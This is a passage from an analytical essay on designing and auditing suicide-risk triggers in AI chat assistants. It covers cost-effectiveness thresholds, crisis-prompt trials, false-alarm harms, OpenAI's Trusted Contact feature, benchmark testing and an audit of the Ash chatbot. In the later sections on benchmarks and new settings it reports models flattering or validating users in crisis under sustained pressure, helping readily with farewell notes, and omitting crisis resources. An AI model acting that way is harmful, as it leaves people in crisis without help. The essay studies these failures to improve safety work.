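Under the threshold rule, however, a low predictive value is acceptable when B is much larger than H. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) worked out how accurate a prediction has to be for intervention to be cost-effective. They simulated US adults with a primary care doctor and offered those at high predicted risk one of two interventions. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. They counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

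| | Phone follow-up | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Predictive value needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Predictive value needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.15% |

Phone follow-up was therefore worth its cost even if more than 99% of the people flagged would not have attempted suicide. Three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at that specificity, so all three were accurate enough for phone follow-up, and one was also accurate enough for therapy. Doctors already accept similar odds when treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. US guidelines recommend offering these patients blood thinners once their annual risk of stroke passes 0.6% to 2%.

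*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports that, in England, using a tool called OxMIS to select people with severe mental illness for closer care could save money and slightly improve health at a risk threshold of 1%. But the review warns that frequent false positives can cause "alarm fatigue", in which staff stop paying attention.

Halving the population's suicide risk barely changed the predictive value that Ross and colleagues required, which is consistent with H / (H + B), since that formula doesn't include the base rate. But halving the risk doubled the sensitivity required, from 17% to 34%.

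The figures don't apply directly to a chatbot. A person made the follow-up calls, nearly four per patient on average, and a banner is a much weaker intervention. When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed effect of the calls, the predictive value needed for attempts doubled to 1.6%. Their evidence that the interventions work came mostly from people who had sought emergency care, often after a suicide attempt, and they considered it too early to deploy any particular model widely. They also counted only wasted money and time as the harm of a false alarm, because they had no data from primary care on other harms such as stigma. In a chat, those other harms could easily make up most of H.

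Nielssen and colleagues' alternative of treating everyone alike works for some of an assistant's measures, such as a permanent menu link to crisis resources, which bothers nobody. A notice that interrupts the conversation needs a trigger, as the last row of the net benefit table shows. State laws on crisis referrals may require a notice regardless of the calculated net benefit.

### What crisis prompts achieve

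B is an average over all the true cases who see the prompt, including those who ignore it. The best evidence on how many people act on such prompts comes from Koko, the support service whose safety plans now appear in Claude's banner. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) covered 1,580 Koko users whose posts the service's classifiers or moderators had flagged as signs of a crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Half were also asked how likely they were to use them, and those who said "not likely" could pick a reason and read a short reply to it. For example, a user who feared a police visit read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

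Among those who answered a survey some hours later, 48.9% of the group with the extra prompt said they had used a crisis service, versus 39.8% of the others. Only 41% of users answered. If those who didn't answer used no service, the figures drop to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person using a service for about every 23 who got the prompt. Morris is a co-founder of Koko, and the trial relied on what users said they had done.

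Estimates of how much such prompts help vary across later trials. In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), 78% of social media users who received a one-minute exercise from Koko said they had used the resources it offered, compared with 39% of those who received only a hotline number. The exercise also reduced hopelessness slightly more than the hotline number did over the next ten minutes. Use of the resources was again self-reported, and the two groups may not have had the same resources to choose from.

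Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, measured behavior directly and found no such gain. The trial took place on the website of the Dutch suicide helpline, among people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to get in touch. After reading a message tailored to their reason for not getting in touch, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. The most common reason was that people thought their problems weren't serious enough, which Koko's prompt deliberately did not address for fear of seeming dismissive.

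All three trials compared a better prompt with a plain one, so none measured the effect of a plain helpline notice compared with no notice. Some of the 16% in Koko's comparison group would probably have sought help anyway. Even if the notice prompted all of them to seek help, a B of 200 would mean that the benefit to each person who used a service equalled the harm of 1,250 needless notices. That is plausible if a call sometimes prevents a suicide attempt, but nobody has shown it for these notices. Contact with a helpline also doesn't always lead to further care. In one study in the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers whom a US helpline had referred went on to use mental health care.

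It is reasonable to think that contacting someone the user knows would help more. In the survey *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 39.8% of people who sought help in a crisis turned to family or friends, while 17.5% contacted the national 988 hotline. But an alert only helps if the person contacted can reach the user, and it can do harm even if they can't. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested a wellness chatbot called Sona, whose clinicians phoned users after a questionnaire answer or a conversation suggested suicidal thoughts. In the second phase, clinicians first tried to reach users within 12 minutes on average, but got through to only 73 of the 172 people with alerts.

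### What false alarms cost

The harm from false alarms is harder to estimate, because most of the evidence is about what people fear, not what has happened to them. Among the reluctant users in Koko's trial, 42.5% said they didn't want the police called, and 53.1% said they just wanted to chat. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite a study in which 40% of suicidal helpline callers named fear of hospitalization as a barrier to getting help. According to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), one reason teenagers avoid in-person mental health care is fear that their caregivers will automatically be involved.

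Those fears matter when software alerts someone without the user's agreement. School monitoring software can scan pupils' accounts and report worrying text to staff, so after a false alarm about a short story, a pupil may have to explain private writing to a teacher or parent. H is higher still for a police welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. If a needless visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, H equals B and the threshold is 50%. Sona's clinicians could request such a check, but only for someone at acute risk whose safety they couldn't otherwise confirm.

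A plain prompt seems to do little harm. Nearly 75% of Koko users who answered the follow-up survey rated their experience as good, as did 70% of those who hadn't used a crisis service. Koko also let people say the flag was wrong, and about 18% of flagged users did. But 41% of those who did and later answered the survey reported using a crisis service. Some had probably denied a real crisis, so a company shouldn't count every dismissed notice as a false alarm.

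H also grows with repetition. One unneeded notice is trivial, but a novelist who sees the same one every evening may learn to ignore it, and so miss it if they ever need it.

The trigger may do the most harm to people it never flags, because users who know that an assistant can alert someone may stop telling it how they feel. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions who had used language models for support. The participants valued disclosing things at their own pace without being judged, and many took steps to protect their privacy. They also considered the models inadequate for a crisis, which suggests that some wouldn't want a model to manage theirs.

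In the invented example, the alert reaches 11 true cases per 100,000 conversations. If the existence of alerts led one in ten of the 150 users in crisis to hide their crisis, the helpline notice would miss about eight of the 80 people it would otherwise reach. H / (H + B) doesn't include that loss, which comes from having the feature. Raising the threshold may not undo it. Making alerts optional is a better remedy, since people who would be deterred by them can leave them off.

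### Gathering more evidence before acting

An assistant that is unsure whether to intervene can gather more information first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for a doctor who can order a test. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. For an assistant, the obvious test is to ask the user directly.

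Sona's instructions are to respond to any direct disclosure of suicidal thoughts, and to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs, such as hopelessness or giving possessions away, occur together. This is close to a score with an overriding sign, although Glasner and colleagues give no points or cut-off. A crude score is suitable here because a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken phone call.

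Human review can serve as a second test for the trigger whose flags are right 12% of the time at OpenAI's published base rate, which is too low for an alert. If reviewers recognize 90% of the true cases and reject 90% of the false ones, their approval multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to about 55%. Review also delays the response and misses one in ten true cases. The gain would be smaller if reviewers often made the same mistakes as the classifier, which is likely when both read the same ambiguous text.

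### Trusted Contact in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026, nine months after saying it was considering such a feature. It has five stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | An adult user names one other adult, who must accept within a week |
| Automated flag | Software looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Notice to the user | ChatGPT warns that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them |
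| Human review | Trained staff read the conversation, with the aim of deciding in under an hour |
| Limited message | The contact learns that suicide came up in a worrying way and gets advice on how to help, but sees none of the chat |

Most of these stages lower H. The user has agreed to the alert in advance and chosen who will receive it. The message reveals little and includes a warning that the system may have misread the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation goes to human review under this feature only if the user has received the notice, so users don't have to wonder whether staff are secretly reading. The notice could also help by itself if it prompts the user to call the contact before OpenAI does. Users can remove their contact in the settings, but OpenAI describes no way for them to say that a flag is wrong, as Koko's users could.

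Reviewers never see a conversation that the automated flag misses, so it would be a serious problem if the flagging software underestimated severity, as OpenAI's content-blocking classifier did in 2025. Lowering the threshold works if the classifier underestimates severity by a similar amount in every conversation. If its errors occur mainly in certain conversations, such as very long ones, a lower threshold will add false alarms in all the others, and the company should correct the probabilities first.

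OpenAI hasn't published how often its reviewers reject flags or how often its alerts are mistaken, so outsiders can't tell whether the alerts would pass a 20% threshold. The review time also makes the feature unsuitable for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI says it is not an emergency service.

The biggest weakness so far seems to be that people don't know the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) says that neither its reporter, a regular ChatGPT user, nor her editor had been told about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature doesn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI says it is working on that. A spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

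Trusted Contact also has to be set up before a crisis. ChatGPT may suggest it to someone who is already in distress, but the contact must accept the invitation before any alert can go out. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. If only 5% of users in crisis had set it up, the feature would miss at least 95% of them, however accurate the detector was.

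The people who name a contact may not be those who need one most. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the setup steps simple, and people with experience of suicidal thoughts had told her in focus groups that they wanted an option like this. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes that may never name a contact, and a trigger that counts feeling like a burden as a warning sign would then flag a user with no contact to alert.

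## Testing a trigger before release

A company can find out whether a checklist, a classifier or an LLM judge makes the best trigger by running all three on the same conversations and comparing their flags with the same set of clinician labels. The rules of the comparison matter, because a careless test can make almost any method look good.

### A head-to-head test

The test should use a random sample of real conversations that played no part in choosing the signs, training the classifier or adjusting the judge's instructions. Each user's conversations have to be either all in the test or all left out, since a classifier trained on some of them might recognize the person in the rest. The target and labels can come from the earlier specification for a helpline notice.

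| Method | What it does | Condition for a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight checklist | A language model marks each sign as present or absent, and software adds them up | Clinicians fix the list in advance |
| Learned classifier | Gives each conversation a number from 0 to 1 | Its training data come from other users |
| LLM judge | Reads the whole conversation and rates it | It is the same language model that fills in the checklist |
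| Clinician | Reads the conversation and rates it | The clinician did not help to make the labels |

Using the same language model for the checklist and the judge avoids the problem in *Beyond the Flag*, where the checklist used a weaker model than the judge. The company should also test the most serious sign alone as a fifth method, since a single sign did better than the full SAD PERSONS scale.

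The checklist and the judge use different scales, so the company should compare them at equal numbers of flags. In the invented example of 100,000 conversations with 150 true cases, the checklist triggered the helpline notice at two signs and flagged 6,000 conversations, including 80 true cases. The company would compare these with the 6,000 conversations the judge scored highest. If those included 98 true cases, the judge would have found 18 more people in crisis and raised 18 fewer false alarms.

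With equal flags, the winner doesn't depend on how anyone values a false alarm. False positives are simply the flags minus the true positives, and putting that into the formula for net benefit gives

difference in net benefit = extra true cases / (n × (1 − t)),

which is positive at every threshold t if the judge finds more true cases.

Having both methods flag the same number of conversations also saves a lot of labelling, because conversations that both or neither flag don't affect which method is better. If the checklist and the judge each flag 6,000 conversations and 4,000 of these are the same, clinicians need to label only the 2,000 that each method flagged alone, without knowing which method flagged them. Suppose 42 of the labelled conversations are true cases, 30 flagged by the judge and 12 by the checklist. Two equally good methods would usually get between 15 and 27 each, so the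 judge is probably better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly

true cases = 7.85 × share of true cases on which the methods disagree / (difference in sensitivity)².

In the example, the methods disagree on 28% of the true cases and their sensitivities differ by 12 percentage points, so the test needs about 150 true cases. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 610 true cases, which would require roughly 400,000 conversations at a base rate of 0.15%. A test of the alert would have to be even larger, because the alert flags only 50 of every 100,000 conversations.

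No clinician can read 100,000 conversations, so for that comparison the company needs a smaller sample. The sample should include extra high-scoring conversations, which are then weighted to match their real share. The company should also record how many messages pass between the first "yes" label and each method's flag, since a correct flag may come too late to help.

If the checklist and a more complex model perform equally well, the company should use the checklist, because its errors are easier to trace. Extra complexity has also added little accuracy in the past. For example, Shortreed and colleagues' complex models gained one point of AUC in predicting suicide attempts. Before the test, the company should decide how many extra true cases the complex model must find to justify being less transparent. That number should be small for a helpline notice, because each extra case is a person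 in crisis.

### Why test scores look too good

The Verily filter's sensitivity and specificity of about 99% were measured on messages written by language models. Nelson and colleagues had the models write 100 crisis messages for each of nine categories, including abuse, psychosis and suicide. A model asked for a message about suicide will usually mention suicide, but a real user may only hint at it.

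Only 900 of the messages could be used to test for false alarms, because the rest were crises. The filter wrongly flagged seven of the 900, so its true specificity on such messages could be anywhere from about 98.4% to 99.6%. At OpenAI's base rate of 0.15%, even that narrow range means that anywhere from 9% to 27% of flags would be correct.

Nelson and colleagues ran two other companies' filters on the same messages and then on 794 messages from NVIDIA's dataset.

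| Filter | Verily messages: sensitivity | Verily messages: specificity | NVIDIA messages: sensitivity | NVIDIA messages: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99% | 99% | 98% | 86% |
| OpenAI moderation | 42% | 99.9% | 88% | 90% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 76% | 76% | 91% | 89% |

Verily's filter led OpenAI's in sensitivity by 57 percentage points on Verily's messages but by 10 on NVIDIA's, where the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly. The lead probably shrank mainly because Verily's messages covered problems such as neglect and substance misuse, which OpenAI's model was not built to find, while NVIDIA's were about suicide and self-harm. NVIDIA had also trained its filter on some of the messages in its own dataset. A company that tests only on its own data can therefore get a very misleading ranking.

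Conversations written by clinicians have some of the same problems. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested ASTRA, a language model instructed to look for eight kinds of risky behavior in therapy chats, four by the user and four by the chatbot. Three clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations with these categories in mind, and the people who labelled them followed the same instructions as the model. Both choices probably made it easier for the model and the labellers to agree.

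ASTRA's sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100%. It was lowest for rude or otherwise inappropriate chatbot replies, at 55% in the second half of the test and 68% over both halves. ASTRA detected every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but the margin of error extends down to 84%, which implies that there were only about 21 such conversations. Its sensitivity was lower, at 74%, for cases where the chatbot had responded badly to self-harm.

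ASTRA's results also show how errors build up in a checklist. Each of the eight labels was at least 91% accurate, but 22 of the 100 conversations had at least one wrong label. A score that added up these labels would be wrong for about one conversation in five.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, in which language models play the users. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, researchers at the company Spring Health had clinicians and LLM judges rate 90 of the simulated conversations. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between an LLM judge and the clinicians' consensus. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge was better than a clinician, because a consensus is steadier than one person's ratings.

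These averages don't show how seriously the clinicians sometimes disagreed. When they differed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The four LLM judges tested gave the worst rating in 77–85% of the cases where the clinicians' consensus did, so a company using one to test its assistant would miss at least 15% of the most harmful behavior.

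The simulated users were only fairly realistic, with a median communication score of 3 out of 5. Clinicians rated suicide risk at the level the researchers intended in 72% of cases, and usually lower in the rest. If a company used the intended level as the label, more than a quarter of its labels would conflict with the clinicians' ratings. Simulated users are still useful for testing rare situations and for checking a new model quickly. But a company should measure error rates on real conversations, as *Beyond Simulations* set out to do with 20,000 chats from the mental health app Ash.

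A test set should separate easy conversations from hard ones. Anthropic groups its single-message tests into clear risk, harmless requests such as research on suicide prevention, and ambiguous cases such as fiction or indirect distress. One overall score could hide poor results on the ambiguous cases, where the choice between a checklist and a judge probably matters most.

### Noticing distress and acting on it

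A chatbot can notice that a user is at risk and still respond badly. In only 1.5% of their ratings in the VERA-MH study, clinicians judged that the chatbot had failed to flag the risk. But in 53%, they judged that it had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe, and in another 15%, that it had not provided a specific 24-hour crisis service. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better.

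*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 25 models, most of them newer. The benchmark, made at Scale AI, has 718 conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Each conversation has its own list of criteria for a good reply, weighted from 1 to 20. Three LLM judges decide which criteria the final reply meets, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns.

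In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, its final reply missed at least one action on the list for connecting the user to help. Most of these replies still offered some help, but the advice was usually incomplete or generic. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model had pointed the user to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trusted at some point in 94.5% of them, and in the final reply in 82%.

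The best model missed an action in 15.9% of the conversations where it recognized the crisis, and the worst in 69.6%. Models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping.

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98% | 99% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Recognizing the distress | 83% | 93% |
| Giving suitable crisis resources | 70% | 87% |
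| Suggesting steps to reduce the distress | 46% | 75% |

Some of the missing actions may reflect a disagreement about what good support looks like. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion they had missed, the models could usually recognize that it did but still preferred their own reply. In about 39% of the cases involving crisis resources, they explicitly defended leaving the resource out. The study doesn't establish whether the clinicians or the models were right.

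A separate trigger could fill part of this gap, because the app can show a helpline notice whatever the assistant writes. But the trigger can't provide more personal help, such as asking someone to stay with the user. A test should therefore record both whether the trigger fired and what help the user received.

DistressBench is itself an additive score, and its weights hardly affected how it ranked models. When Rein and colleagues weighted every criterion equally, the ranking of the 25 models correlated .996 with the original, and no model moved more than two places. This fits Dawes's results, but it supports an equal-weight trigger less than it seems to. Errors on individual conversations can cancel out when scores are averaged over 718 conversations, but a trigger has to be right about each user.

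The benchmark also favors longer replies, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. After an adjustment for length, the top model fell to seventh place. A checklist could have the same weakness, since a talkative user has more chances to mention a sign. A company should check whether its checklist mostly flags long conversations.

A safety filter can also interfere with the response. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of the benchmark runs, apparently because a filter had blocked the reply. This happened in 34.2% of runs in which the user was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and users of the Claude app may not encounter it. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5, but only because it left fewer replies blank. On the conversations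 both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower.

### What the system cards report

AI companies publish some wellbeing results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August. The figures below are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's safety policies. In the adult tests, another model simulates a difficult user over a long conversation.

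| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm, under-18 standards | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Eating disorders, under-18 standards | 63.5% | 80.8% |

The share of unsafe replies about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI calls this increase statistically significant. However, OpenAI reports that experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. Both findings may be right. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its offline tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that contain bad replies from earlier models. Ordinary traffic includes few such conversations, so an experiment on it could miss a real increase unless the experiment was very large.

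OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) adds tests in which usually no single message reveals what the user intends. Adding up weak signs might help most in these conversations. GPT-6 Astra made significant gains on these tests, and it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for users under 18.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on requests involving its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but the safety instructions in the Claude app improved its handling of harmful requests.

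These scores are weak evidence of whether a trigger works, because OpenAI tests its models without most of the safeguards that surround them in ChatGPT, and a reply can comply with its policies without offering any help. The cards are more useful as a reminder to rerun the head-to-head test whenever the model that detects the signs changes.

### What breaks in new settings

A medical risk score performed worse in an outside test than its developer had reported. Hundreds of US hospitals had access to a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 76–83%, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 63% at a Michigan hospital. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays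 but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

Long conversations are an obvious new setting in which to test an assistant. Models scored 74% on DistressBench's single-message tasks and 69% on its conversations, nearly all of which had just three user messages. The conversations may simply have been harder, so the gap doesn't prove that models get worse as a chat goes on. Rein and colleagues also had people try to draw Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite into bad behavior over about 40 exchanges, and 18 of 20 attempts succeeded. Most often, the model flattered or validated a user in crisis without intervening.

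Labelling long conversations message by message can be very difficult. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians rate whether each of the assistant's replies was safe, but dropped these ratings because agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of about 0.03). The clinicians agreed fairly well on the specific criteria for the final reply. Before a company asks clinicians to label when a trigger should have fired, it should check on a few dozen conversations that they can agree.

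Users also ask for practical help while showing signs of distress. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that in Transluce's simulated conversations, most models helped too readily with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test set should include such requests in both distressed and ordinary conversations, so that a trigger can't score well by flagging all or none of them.

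The Verily messages and DistressBench are only in English, and DistressBench's criteria assume American crisis services. Good results on them don't show that a trigger works in Portuguese or in a dialect of English. "I'm dead" can mean that something is funny, and a literal translation of a list of signs would miss how people in another culture describe despair. The company needs conversations from real speakers of each language or dialect, and clinicians who speak it to label them.

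Teenagers need their own test too. On DistressBench, models scored 70.7% on conversations with users under 18 and 71.0% on those with adults. The similar scores offer limited reassurance because the criteria for minors didn't cover the resources that a minor in particular would need. In an earlier study, general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers in crisis to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. A helpline notice might also have to work differently for a 14-year-old who fears their parents will find out.

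A trigger can work well on average and still barely work for some groups. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide After Mental Health Visits* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) tested two models on records from seven US health systems. The logistic regression model had an AUC of 83% for White patients, 78% for Black patients, 64% for patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, and 60%, not far above chance, for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The last two estimates are uncertain because those groups had few deaths, but a company that checked only the overall AUC would not have seen these differences at all.

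The sample problem is much worse for small groups. If 2% of conversations are in a particular language, the example's random sample of 100,000 would contain about three true cases in that language. The company would have to collect extra conversations in that language or admit that it doesn't know how well the trigger works there.

### What a company should report

Two standards from medical research cover most of what a report on testing a wellbeing trigger needs. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge whether such a study is biased and whether it applies to their own setting.

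| Standard | What it asks about | What a company should state |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | The reason for the sample size | How many true cases there were, and what difference between methods the test could detect |
| TRIPOD+AI | Who judged the outcome, if it needs interpretation | The labellers' qualifications and languages, and how often they disagreed |
| TRIPOD+AI | How the researchers chose the threshold | The cut-off for each intervention, and whether anyone adjusted it on the test data |
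| TRIPOD+AI | Differences between development and test data | Whether the conversations were real or simulated, and the share that were true cases |
| TRIPOD+AI | Performance in important groups, with margins of error | Results by language, age and length of conversation |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the data suit the intended use | Whether ordinary users, including novelists and students, were in the sample |
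| PROBAST+AI | Whether people judged the outcome without knowing the predictors | What the labellers could see |

A company can't fully meet the last condition when the target is a state, because clinicians have to read the same words that the trigger scores. It can still hide the checklist's total and the judge's rating from the clinicians. Otherwise, a clinician who is unsure about a conversation may go along with the software, and the test would count that agreement as a correct flag.

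## Auditing a trigger in use

A trigger that did well in tests before release can still fail once millions of people use it. Users write in ways the tests didn't cover, the company changes the model, and some flags lead to no action. To find these failures, the company has to keep checking how the trigger handles real conversations, including the ones it doesn't flag.

### The audit of Ash

The most detailed public example is an audit of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, described in *Beyond Simulations* by Caitlin Stamatis and colleagues. Ash gives crisis resources in its own replies, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner when it finds a risk of suicide or self-harm. The audit counted a failure only if a user at risk got resources from neither the chatbot nor the banner.

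The researchers drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge read each one four times. Whenever the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
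| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Cases the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot, Ash, had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm, not suicide. One user mentioned it with an ambiguous abbreviation as the conversation ended. Another promised Ash to contact someone, but Ash gave no helpline number. The third felt like self-harming, felt much better after talking to Ash, and later left grateful feedback, so some clinicians might call that conversation a success.

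For a designer, the 80 misses matter more than the three failures. If all 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged were true cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15%. Nobody checked those 456, and if some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. One user had taught Ash a private code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts, which no fixed list of signs would have included, and later used only the code. The classifier didn't flag it, but Ash recognized the code and gave crisis resources.

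### What six true cases can show

Clinicians had so far read only conversations the judge had flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues also had them read 600 random ones without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. Six of the 600 (1%) were true cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The judge flagged 11 of the 600, including all six true cases, so its sensitivity was 6/6 and its positive predictive value was 6/11 (55%).

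The paper reports no failures in 600 conversations and concludes that at most about 0.5% of conversations end in one. This reasoning is sound because, if the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%. In general, seeing no failures in n conversations puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate.

But that is a rate per conversation, and 99% of the conversations had nothing to miss, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean failing in half of the true cases. The share of true cases that end in failure is more useful, but only six conversations provide evidence about it. If the judge missed 46% of all cases, it would still catch six out of six about 2.5% of the time (0.54⁶), which is the usual limit for a 95% margin of error. The same arithmetic applies to Ash's responses, so the random sample can't rule out that 46% of users at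 risk got no crisis resources.

The true share is probably much lower, because the judge screened all 20,000 conversations and led clinicians to only three failures. The paper estimates 3 to 5.5 failures in total, after allowing for cases the judge may have missed. This assumes that the judge finds failures as easily as other cases. I expect failures to be harder for any language model to find, because a user's words that are obscure enough to get past both the classifier and the chatbot may well get past a third model too.

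The drop from three failures in September to none in December isn't evidence of improvement either. If the failure rate had stayed the same, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of all three falling in September. The researchers made the rule for flags stricter in December because clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms, but the stricter rule doesn't explain the drop, since the judge had flagged each of the September failures at least three times.

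The judge's instructions also have two problems, either of which could have made it less likely to flag a conversation. They describe false alarms as "deeply harmful", an odd emphasis when the judge's flags go only to a clinician. They state that the classifier had not flagged the conversation, which was untrue for the 456 it had flagged. However, they do include a direction to flag ambiguous conversations that show a worrying pattern.

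Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from it. The sample includes only users who agreed to share their data for research. None of this makes the results wrong, and the blinded review was a good safeguard, but nobody outside the team can recheck the labels because the transcripts are private.

### Sampling for rare cases

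Auditing a trigger is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for Ash, whose users come to talk about their mental health, because true cases are rarer. If 0.15% of conversations are true cases, a random sample of 600 would contain 0.9 on average and would have a 41% chance of containing none. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 30. If the trigger caught 24 of those, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a margin of error from 61% to 92%. At two minutes per conversation, a clinician would need about 670 hours to read all 20,000.

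The weighted sampling described for calibration also reduces the work of auditing, with separate sampling rates for flagged, near-threshold and unflagged conversations. The table applies it to the invented example of 100,000 conversations, where the helpline notice appears when a conversation has two or more signs.

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | True cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
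|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (two or more signs) | 6,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Near the threshold (one sign) | 14,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Unflagged (no signs) | 80,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100,000 | 7,500 | 26 | | 148 |

The estimated sensitivity is 80/148, or 54%. A simple random sample of 7,500 would have contained only about 11 cases instead of 26.

The estimate for the group with no signs is the least certain. Two cases in a sample of 4,000 conversations are compatible with anywhere from 5 to 144 cases in the whole group, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 32% to 71%, even if the other two estimates are exactly right. A company that reads only flagged conversations learns nothing about how many cases are in this group, however many it reads.

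The standard rule for dividing up the labels gives each group a share proportional to

size of group × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the group's rate of true cases. In the example, about 58% of the labels should go to conversations with no signs, although fewer than one in 1,000 of those is a true case. Safety teams may be reluctant to spend most of their clinicians' time on ordinary chats about recipes and homework, but that is where the unknown misses are.

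An LLM judge can reduce this work by picking out suspicious conversations from the unflagged ones, as one did for Ash. Clinicians then read most of its picks and a small random sample of the rest. The judge should be a different model from the one that reads the signs, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

Long conversations also need extra sampling. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and a random sample would contain mostly short ones.

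### Flags without action

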